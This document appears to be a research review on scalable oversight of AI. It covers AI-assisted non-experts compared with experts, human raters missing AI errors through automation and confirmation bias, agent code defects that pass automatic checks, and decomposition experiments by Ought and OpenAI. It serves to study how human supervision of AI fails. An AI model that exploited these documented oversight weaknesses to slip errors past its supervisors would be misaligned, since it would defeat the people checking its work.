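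Interpreting lung images is a separate skill. In *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, beginners working without AI interpreted 68.7% of lung clips correctly, users classed as advanced 73.4%, and experts 95.0%. The review *Advances in bedside imaging* describes an AI tool that raised non-experts' accuracy in interpreting lung scans from 68.1% to 93.4% by pointing out important patterns. If experts would have scored 95.0% on the same clips, the tool closed 94% of the gap between non-experts and experts. That would be a more relevant match for oversight, as long as the clinicians judged the patterns themselves and didn't just accept the tool's labels. According to the review, researchers had tested the tool mainly on patients with severe dengue or sepsis.

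### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tried something close to Cotra's health-advice example with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two descriptions of a person with symptoms. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

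The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

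Given the full descriptions, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times those of the AI users. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

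Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. Participants had to describe the case themselves, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that the person's first message left out important information in 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's answers. Critics raise the same problem about the business owner who doesn't know which facts her lawyer needs.

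An even larger part of the loss came afterwards, when participants often left out relevant suggestions they had read. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The models' inconsistency made this harder. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant, however, seems to have held back some symptoms on purpose and used them later to test the model's suggestions.

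The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy people lost. An answer counted as right if it named any relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and people wrote short ones. The trial also ran from August to October 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models might ask better questions or give more consistent advice, though the researchers doubt that higher scores on medical tests would be enough. When they repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

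The trial doesn't compare the public with doctors directly, because the doctors set the answers and no separate group of doctors took the test. Medical training might not solve the whole problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with an AI model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment also typed their own questions to an unreliable model, yet they gained 18 to 28 points from it. Practice probably helped, since they worked through 100 questions with the model and saw the right answer each time, while people in the medical trial had at most two cases and no feedback. They could also check each of the four possible answers with the model, whereas a patient has no such list. People may therefore need both training and a more structured tool, such as the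 interactive one that Zhou and colleagues built for specifying websites, before they can use the information a model can provide.

### Where the matches occur

The reported matches mostly come from tasks that leave the non-expert with little to judge:

| Task | Who judges the content | Assisted non-experts compared with unassisted experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and stories | The non-experts | Worse than expert figures from earlier work |
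| Data science | The non-experts | Worse on average, but as good on two of three tasks if they could code a little |
| Article outlines | The non-experts, using a familiar template | Slightly better |
| Lung scans | The software, then expert readers | About as good |
| Age of a pregnancy | The software | Equivalent within 2 days |

When non-experts had to judge quality for themselves, they did best if they already knew something about the field. The clearest examples are the marketing specialists at IG and the consultants with some coding skill. They seem to have got the practical skill from the tool and to have had enough judgement to use it. This gives some support to the hope that experts can supervise AI systems slightly beyond their own ability, but less to the idea that anyone could supervise a system in any field.

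The studies also differ in how much people contributed beyond what the AI could do alone. In the 2022 experiment, people added about 10 points to the model's best score, but in the medical trial they failed to use most of the models' knowledge. In the pregnancy trial, the software produced every estimate, so the comparison hardly applies. The study at IG did not score the AI's own outlines, so the outsiders' excellent outlines could reflect good judgement or simply be the AI's work. Those scores would have made the study much more informative about oversight.

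Neither ultrasound trial had beginners scan patients without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap between beginners and experts the tools closed. Beginners would presumably have done much worse without it, especially at dating a pregnancy. But for lung scans, where both groups scored close to 100%, an unaided group would have shown how difficult the task was.

### How long the work takes

The IG study comes closest to comparing speed. Vendraminelli and colleagues asked whether outsiders could do the experts' work with "equivalent speed and quality". Rand reports that planning an article took 23 minutes on average with AI and about 63 without it. Writing it took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without, for a total of 45 minutes instead of about 150.

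These averages combine all three groups, so they don't show how long the writers took without AI. The writers were only 12 of the 78 participants, and they were probably faster than the rest. But to match the assisted average, they would have needed to finish both tasks in 45 minutes, less than a third of the average for everyone working without AI. The assisted outsiders were therefore likely faster than the unassisted writers, though the averages don't prove it.

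The technology specialists were faster, but their articles were worse than the writers', and many of them had saved time by pasting in text that they couldn't judge. If an expert has to rewrite such an article afterwards, the company may save nothing. For example, if a technology specialist spends 45 minutes on an article and an editor then needs an hour to repair it, the article has taken 105 minutes, including an hour of the expert time that the tool was supposed to save.

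The 2022 experiment limited participants to five minutes per QuALITY question. Four people voting on an answer could therefore spend up to 20 minutes on it in total, about as long as one person would need to read the story. Bowman and colleagues could not compare this with the speed of the experts, who had no time limit. For MMLU, they report that the average conversation with the model had about 11 turns, but not how long people took. MMLU also has no expert time, since its expert score is only an estimate. The medical trial has none because no doctors took the test.

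The main findings from BCG and the two ultrasound trials cover only quality, but other ultrasound research has timed non-experts. The review *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* describes a study of intensive-care clinicians with little ultrasound training. With AI guidance, they took a median of 1.5 minutes to find one standard view of the heart and 2.3 minutes to find another. About 96% of their scans were usable within five minutes. That is quick enough for an emergency, but we can't tell from these figures whether an expert would have been quicker.

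In the same study, the AI found only 56% to 70% of patients whose hearts were pumping poorly, even though the pictures it used were clear and quickly taken. A clinician who relied on it would have missed the rest.

Another review, *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, cites randomised trials in which AI guidance helped beginners scan faster or get better pictures. Those trials measure how much the tool helps beginners, not whether it makes them as fast as an expert. In the earlier study of pregnancy scans, the software needed less than three seconds on a phone after each sweep, so almost all of the time goes into preparing and scanning the patient. The tool may save more time in training, since novices learned to use it in a day.

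### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive study could build on the trial at BCG. An AI system would write many data analyses, some with serious mistakes, and participants would decide whether each one is sound. Researchers would randomly assign consultants to work with or without a tool that helps them check, and do the same with data scientists. They would also record the tool's own verdicts without human input. A separate panel of specialists would agree on the right answers beforehand, and these would be hidden from participants during the study.

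Participants would get the client's question and the finished analysis, but no list of things to look for, because working that out is the part of the job that caused so much trouble in the medical trial. They could practise with the tool on other analyses first, because a supervisor would normally have used it before. They would be timed from opening an analysis to giving a final verdict.

Before starting, the researchers would set two margins, and the assisted consultants would have to meet both. For example, they might have to come within 5 percentage points of the unassisted data scientists' accuracy and take no more than 10% longer. The researchers would also compare how many of the AI's mistakes each group caught.

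This would take far more experts than any of these studies had. If both groups are truly 80% accurate, a 5-point margin requires about 790 independent judgements per group. If each person checks ten analyses and the correlation between one person's answers (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 1,500 judgements from 150 people per group. A study with two groups of data scientists would therefore need 300 of them. Widening the margin to 10 points would reduce the total to about 76 data scientists, which a large company might manage.

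If the assisted consultants caught about as many mistakes as the data scientists and did better than the tool alone, they would have matched the experts for reasons that matter to oversight. Repeating the study with people who know less about data than typical consultants would then show whether they hit the same limit as the technology specialists at IG.

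## Do assisted non-experts notice when the AI is wrong?

Assisted non-experts mostly don't notice when the AI is wrong. In recent experiments that scored the AI's mistakes separately, people with AI help usually caught 20% to 40% of them. Some kinds of help lowered that share. This drop hardly showed in overall accuracy, because people also became more accurate where the AI was right. The product inspectors described earlier did much better, but they could compare the AI's answer with a picture of a faultless product, and most non-experts have nothing as reliable.

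### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two well-known biases can make people miss an AI's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe, wherever the belief came from.

Someone with automation bias may accept a wrong answer without checking it, so a rule that makes people check could help. Confirmation bias is harder to deal with because it affects the checking itself. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that her landlord may keep part of her deposit, because her lease has a cleaning clause, the law allows deductions for cleaning, and she has missed the deadline to object. The first two claims are true, but she has until next month to object. She finds the clause in her lease and the rule on a government website.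 By then she is sure that the AI is right, so she never checks the deadline.

### Another look at the 2022 experiment

The participants in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment seemed to avoid both biases. They beat an unreliable model by about 10 points and said they did it by cross-examining the model. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their conversations and makes that explanation less certain. If cross-examination explained the gain, longer conversations should have ended in right answers more often. But on MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of conversations from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

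The paper suggests that participants may have used the simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole MMLU result. Participants working alone scored 57.2%. If they picked at random among the four options whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model, given a simple prompt, was also right 57.2% of the time. Keeping the 43% and taking the model's answer for the other 57% gives 43 + 0.572 × 57, or about 75.6%. With the model's help, participants scored 75.4%.

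The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that the model did equally well on the questions people knew and the ones they didn't. If it did better on the questions they knew, they would have scored below 75.6% by deferring, so they must have caught some of its errors to make up the difference. Conversation length is also weak evidence, because people probably talk longer about hard questions, which they would often get wrong anyway.

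The results on the reading questions, from QuALITY, look more favourable to the participants. Conversation length had no relation to accuracy there, and the same calculation predicts a score of 72%, almost five points below the 76.8% they achieved. Participants could check the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the story, which they couldn't do with the exam questions.

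### Questions that people can't answer alone

*Confirmation bias* reports two new studies of how people judge a model when they know little about the subject themselves. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered one question on each of four subjects. They first answered alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on every question beforehand, and they chose each person's questions so that it had answered exactly one of the four wrong. They also gave participants the questioning tips that had seemed to work in 2022.

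Participants improved from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that GPT-3.5 scored on its own. The paper cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

The 192 participants each answered one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right, compared with the half expected from random guessing. GPT-3.5 had got the other questions right, but the overall score implies that participants answered about 18% of them wrongly. They therefore introduced about 100 errors while correcting 72.

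Even 37.5% overstates how many errors people noticed. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In another 12, the participant made a mistake, already knew the answer, used an outside source or learned nothing useful from the conversation. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, in which people got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. There would be fewer contradictions to find if a model's mistakes were consistent with each other.

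These participants spent about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. The second study removed both limits. Its 106 participants, freelancers in the UK, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read an answer from GPT-4 (right 75% of the time), and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools.

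Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. The list began with an instruction to look up each of those words.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% |
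| People who saw its answer and the list | 73% |
| People who researched without AI | 73% |

Researching each question for twenty minutes did not make participants more accurate than GPT-4, but it did make them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The paper's explanation is confirmation bias. As in the tenant's case, participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

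The same pattern could also appear if questions that misled GPT-4 tend to mislead anyone who reads the same web pages. Separating the two explanations requires comparing participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Only ten people did so, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

Those ten people's scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 12 points in this group and 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answer without the list. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have moved people's scores closer to GPT-4's own, which helps poor researchers but holds back good ones.

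The list might have worked better if GPT-4 had written a better one. Experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Non-experts can't easily tell which suggestions are useful, so participants still had the difficulty the tool was supposed to remove.

### When the AI suggests several answers

Showing people several AI answers gives them less reason to accept the first one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, researchers showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each, for 191 of the questions on which the model was least confident, from a set of 1,886. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above GPT-5-mini's 37.7%.

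Most of that gain came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where GPT-5-mini's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, which was not statistically significant. The lead over GPT-5-mini was also less than one question out of the 122 test questions.

The researchers also tried subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them, and passed the parts where its confidence was below 80% to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on factual questions that need a web search, but did not change on three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect that the model's parts covered the topic of each conversation rather than whether one speaker was deceiving the other. If so, a person may answer every part correctly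 and still not know who is lying.

Shi and colleagues tested versions of both tools on a larger scale. Their 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 AI safety questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a chatbot was lying. One tool showed three suggested answers from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet. The other used Google's Gemini to split the question into subtasks. In the table below, each score is for the most common answer among three raters, and the figures in the first row were calculated from the published totals.

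| | Alone, sorted by Sonnet's answers | With Sonnet's suggestions | Alone, sorted by Gemini's answers | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI is right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Accuracy where the AI is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

People with Sonnet's suggestions caught 44% fewer of its errors than people working alone, and those with Gemini's subtasks caught 40% fewer. This drop isn't visible in the last row, which on its own suggests that the tools made little difference. Raters with help also did worse on the cases that matter most for safety. They wrongly passed 10.3% of unsafe detailed plans without help, 18.8% with the suggestions and 15.1% with the subtasks.

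Shi and colleagues tried to prevent deference by putting the three suggestions in random order and hiding Sonnet's confidence, so raters couldn't tell which answer it ranked highest. Even so, when the highest-ranked answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% of the time on a set of questions about human values. They would have done better by picking at random. Since the raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, the wrong answer it ranked highest probably also had the most convincing explanation.

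The subtask tool's problem was simpler. It left people too little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and all of them in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reading through finished work.

Shi and colleagues call the comparisons between conditions observational, so the figures don't prove that the tools caused the drop. The AI answers used to sort the questions were also separate from the suggestions that raters saw, and on two of the eight question sets the AI used web search for those answers but not for its suggestions. Still, the drop was about 15 points with each of two tools, which used different models. A difference between the groups of raters would have to be quite large to account for that.

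The smaller study found no such drop, possibly because it tested only the hardest questions. Unaided people got 28.4% of those right, so they had few correct answers to give up.

### Why the useful corrections are hard to find

Oversight could still work if someone knew when to trust the person over the AI. Sonnet answered 65.3% of Shi and colleagues' questions correctly, and unaided people correctly answered another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. The perfect chooser described earlier would therefore score 78.0%. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, the share of all questions that they got right and Sonnet got wrong was only about 7.1%, which lowers the perfect chooser's score to 72.4%. By this measure, the suggestions reduced what people could add to Sonnet's accuracy by over two-fifths.

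None of the rules the researchers tested came close to 78.0%. Only Sonnet was right on 15.5% of the questions, and only people were right on 12.7%, so the choice between them matters on 28.2% of the questions. Always trusting Sonnet gives the right answer on 55% of these, so a rule has to choose correctly more often than that to improve on Sonnet alone. To raise overall accuracy by five points, it would have to choose correctly on about 73% of them.

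Confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. If you take one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini, and 64% if you use agreement among the human raters instead. Researchers can rescale an AI's confidence so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, but this leaves the confident mistakes mixed in with the confident right answers.

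Shi and colleagues also tried a rule based on the content of the question. It found more of the useful human corrections than one of the confidence rules did, but it also overruled more of the AI's right answers. Both rules missed many of the same corrections on questions about deception, where people were relatively often right when the AI was wrong.

A second AI would be a less useful check than a person who hasn't seen the first AI's answer, because Sonnet and Gemini tend to make the same mistakes. On the test questions, picking the correct answer whenever either model gave it would score only 74.9%. Doing the same with people's answers and those of one model would score 78.1% to 79.1%, depending on the model.

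### Giving up on "I don't know"

A supervisor who can't judge an item should say so, because a specialist can then look at it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline any question.

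The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong. The questions asked about details that rarely appear in text online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer. Following its advice therefore couldn't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI for advice declined only 3%. The difference was similarly large in another experiment, where the advice appeared without being requested. People without advice declined 35% of the questions, and those with it declined 1%.

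People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When nothing was at stake, they answered 9.2% correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Yet their average confidence was higher, at 75.9 out of 100 versus 29.6.

Accuracy fell more than the earlier deference calculation would predict. People with AI gave up about two-thirds of the right answers they would have given without it, rather than deferring only where they didn't know the answer.

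These results show how people respond to bad advice, but not how they would treat an AI that is usually right. Participants who had found chatbots reliable on other film questions had some reason to trust this one, and earning a few pence for a quiz gave people little reason to be careful. Some newer models the researchers tried often got five of the six questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether an AI that was usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

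Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes training reward models only on the choices that people feel confident about. This works only if confident people are more often right. In these experiments, the AI raised people's confidence while lowering their accuracy, which could undermine the proposal.

### Hidden defects in an agent's work

AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, give people more to check and fewer signs of where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to supervise an agent that wrote short programs. Each person had six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check with a message explaining why, and in two it contained a defect that the check didn't detect. The researchers told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

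When the check failed, participants readily saw that something was wrong. When it passed, they found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The person's own skill made a large difference:

| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so knowing how to program seems to matter more than knowing the tool. This fits the critics' prediction that experts stay well ahead of non-experts when both have the same AI. However, the top and bottom groups are small, and even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the defects. The study also had no group working without the agent, so it can't show whether the agent made defects harder to notice.

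Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. After 79% of the tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other, 10 said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that five more minutes would have let them find and fix the defects they missed. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking. Those who missed defects often checked something, but some ran tests that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others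 saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

In laboratory science, the share of AI errors that people catch can be lower still. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a lead agent and several supporting agents. The person detected 12% of the supporting agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents also checked each other's work and could find many problems in code and logs, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean the person supervised poorly. The person added a different kind of check by asking whether the results made physical sense. The agents also corrected the person's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

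### What made people defer less

Several changes helped people resist a wrong answer:

| Change | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for accuracy, AI advice on request | Film questions answered correctly | 11% | 16% |
| Money for accuracy, AI advice shown automatically | Film questions answered correctly | 7% | 14% |
| A first round of tasks, with the results | Hidden defects fixed | 28% | 51% |
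| A visible failure in the task just before | Hidden defects fixed | 9% | 50% |
| Arguments for both answers | Confidence in GPT-3.5's answer, for someone who starts at 50% | 83% | 74% |

In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. This small incentive made them ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%, but accuracy stayed well below the 27% that people reached without AI. Larger rewards don't necessarily work better. Some freelancers in *Confirmation bias* could earn $15 for every correct answer, and online research still made them more confident in GPT-4's mistakes.

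Practice with feedback had the largest effect of those tested on a reasonable number of tasks. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had really performed, the participants fixed almost twice as many hidden defects in the second round. The researchers randomised which tasks came first, so easier tasks don't explain the improvement. But every participant got both the practice and the results, so we can't tell which helped. If it was the results, the method wouldn't help people overseeing a system that outperforms every expert.

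Seeing the agent fail may make people check its work more carefully, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had failed openly in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had written one correct program in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If vigilance does fade after a single success, people will supervise a more reliable agent less carefully, because they will seldom see it fail.

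Seeing arguments for both answers also helped when the AI was wrong in the first study in *Confirmation bias*. Half of the participants read GPT-3.5's case for each answer before they questioned the model, and they were more accurate than the others on questions where its original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%). Participants who saw both arguments also gave probabilities further from the truth on average, because they were less sure of the AI's answers, which were usually right.

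This result and that of Shi and colleagues, whose raters caught fewer errors when they saw three suggestions with reasons, can both be true because the studies used different comparison groups. In *Confirmation bias*, the other participants were also questioning GPT-3.5, and many deferred to it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the other raters had no AI. Showing several answers may make people less deferential than an ordinary chat does, yet still leave them catching fewer errors than they would alone.

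Shi and colleagues suggest trying another remedy, which is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Participants in both studies in *Confirmation bias* did this and still deferred to the AI. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it helped.

Hiding the AI's verdict looks more promising. In the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, people who saw the AI's evidence without its verdict caught about as many of its errors as people with no help. However, a judge can sometimes guess the verdict. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of a judge deciding whether a powerful system is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The judge already knows the claim, and may have seen the system be right about almost everything else.

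### A test of error-catching

To settle the question, researchers would need to assign non-experts at random to three groups: one that has a tool, one that sees only the AI's answer, and one that sees nothing from the AI. A fourth group of specialists would work alone, and everyone would judge the same items. The researchers would record the AI's answers beforehand so that they know exactly which mistakes each participant saw.

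The mistakes should be ones the AI really made, since planted ones may look artificial. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers would count those answers separately, because those items go to a specialist instead of being accepted with a mistake. Nobody would learn the right answers until the end.

The AI should be wrong on 25% of the items for half of the participants and on 5% for the rest, to test whether people stop checking when errors are rare. The 5% condition needs many more participants. Suppose people who see only the AI's answer catch 37% of its errors, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. A conventional test needs about 225 judgements of wrong answers in each group. At the 5% error rate, someone who judges 40 items would see only two wrong answers, so each group would need about 124 people, allowing for correlation between each person's answers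 (ρ = 0.1). At the 25% error rate, 43 people per group would be enough.

If people with the tool caught more errors than those who saw only the AI's answer, but no more than people working alone, the tool would only be undoing the harm of showing the answer, and hiding the answer would achieve the same result with less effort. If they caught more errors than people working alone, without rejecting more of the AI's right answers, the tool would have made them better at finding mistakes. Comparing their error-catch rate with the specialists' would then show how much expertise the tool had replaced.

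## Does dividing the work into small steps help?

People may miss an AI's mistakes because they have too much to check at once. Splitting a task into steps small enough for a non-expert to do or check (decomposition) should make checking easier. It has helped with some tasks, mostly those in which each step can be understood on its own. But it also creates new sources of error, and the main experiments haven't shown that it brings non-experts to expert level.

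### Splitting a task and putting it back together

Suppose a walking club is deciding whether to buy a second-hand minibus. The treasurer splits the question into the engine, the bodywork and the insurance, gives each part to a different volunteer, and combines their answers. The decision can go wrong at four points:

- The split can leave something out. Perhaps nobody asks whether the minibus may enter the nearest city's low-emission zone.
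- A volunteer can lack context. The engine may be good enough for short trips, but the volunteer checking it doesn't know that the club drives into the mountains.
- A volunteer can make an ordinary mistake, such as misreading the insurance quote.
- The treasurer can combine the answers badly. Each repair looks cheap, and she doesn't notice that together they cost more than the minibus.

More careful volunteers would prevent only the misread quote.

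Somebody also has to choose the steps. According to *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to get better answers from language models, steps that people design in advance suit tasks with a well-known process but adapt poorly to individual cases. Alternatively, a person or an AI can choose the steps for each case.

### Ought's honest and malicious experts

In 2019, Ought tested factored evaluation on people, without any AI. A judge had to say what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts who could read the whole review gave the judge different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick the judge. The malicious expert could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

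The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. Both experts replied to each question, and a different judge, working under the same rules, decided which reply to trust. That judge could ask further questions, and so on, until a judge chose an answer without asking any questions.

Ought gave participants rules and feedback and expected them to discover good ways of questioning the experts, but they mostly didn't. Many of their strategies worked only for album reviews or for the particular rules of the game. Ought concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on designing strategies, and that a background in probability and logic helps. This weakens the idea that small steps can replace expertise, because choosing the steps may take expertise too.

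The work also grew very quickly. If every judge asks six questions and this continues for three levels, one decision takes 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 sub-questions and still had no answer after two months. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore only one branch and accept each other's answers on the rest, which would reduce the 259 judges to four. Debate also stays short because it follows only one branch.

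### When one bad step sinks the argument

Ought hadn't shown that the method worked reliably, so it moved on to short arguments with a fixed structure. In the next experiment, published in 2020, its own employees acted as the experts. Each expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations that might undermine them.

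Each judge saw a single step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and the whole claim failed if any step seemed invalid. The analysis covered 49 reviews, with about four steps in each full argument:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
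|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% (two claims) | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 42% | 91% | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have scored 51%, so the full argument helped. Judges who saw it accepted only one of the 25 false claims. But the results don't show that it worked better than giving judges the claim with quotations, so the extra splitting may have added nothing.

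The researchers also chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. The best cut-offs for the full argument rejected a step if its most doubtful judge, or nearly the most doubtful, gave it less than a 23% chance of being valid. With more moderate cut-offs, accuracy fell to 59%. The results depended so much on the cut-offs because participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

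Even small error rates on single steps matter when every step has to pass. If judges accept each of five valid steps 90% of the time, independently, the whole argument passes only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Longer arguments need much more reliable judges:

| Chance of accepting each valid step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

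Voting can reduce these errors. If three independent judges each accept a valid step 90% of the time, their majority accepts it 97% of the time, and a valid five-step argument passes 87% of the time. But voting makes things worse when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge spots an invalid step only 40% of the time, a majority of three spots it only 35% of the time. Ought's judges had this weakness, since on average they thought most claims were probably true, including the false ones. That may be why listening to the most doubtful judge worked better than averaging.

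Splitting the work caused some of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the expert supported it with quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through the review but not from any short quotation. True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer might show over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

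### Summaries of books that nobody had read

OpenAI tried decomposition on a much larger scale with an AI model. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so it worked in stages:

1. A fixed program cut the book into about 200 passages.
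2. The model summarised each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised them together. It repeated this at higher levels until it had one summary of the book.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. They didn't have to read the book, because they compared each summary only with the text it summarized, which was either a passage or a set of earlier summaries. But this let errors build up. If an early summary confused two characters, a later one that repeated the mistake would look accurate.

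The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, and some human summaries received the same scores. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than the model's summaries of individual parts of the books, as one would expect if errors build up.

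Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. However, a book contains over 200 of these tasks. By Wu and colleagues' timings, reading a passage and comparing two summaries of it takes about four minutes, so checking all 200 passages would take about 13 hours, slightly longer than reading the book. The method saved time because people checked only a few parts and relied on the model to apply what it had learned to the rest. Training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary worked about as well as training on the whole book.

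Decomposition therefore saved a lot of time in training, but it wouldn't save much for someone who had to be sure that a particular summary was right. It does help them trace a suspicious statement back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

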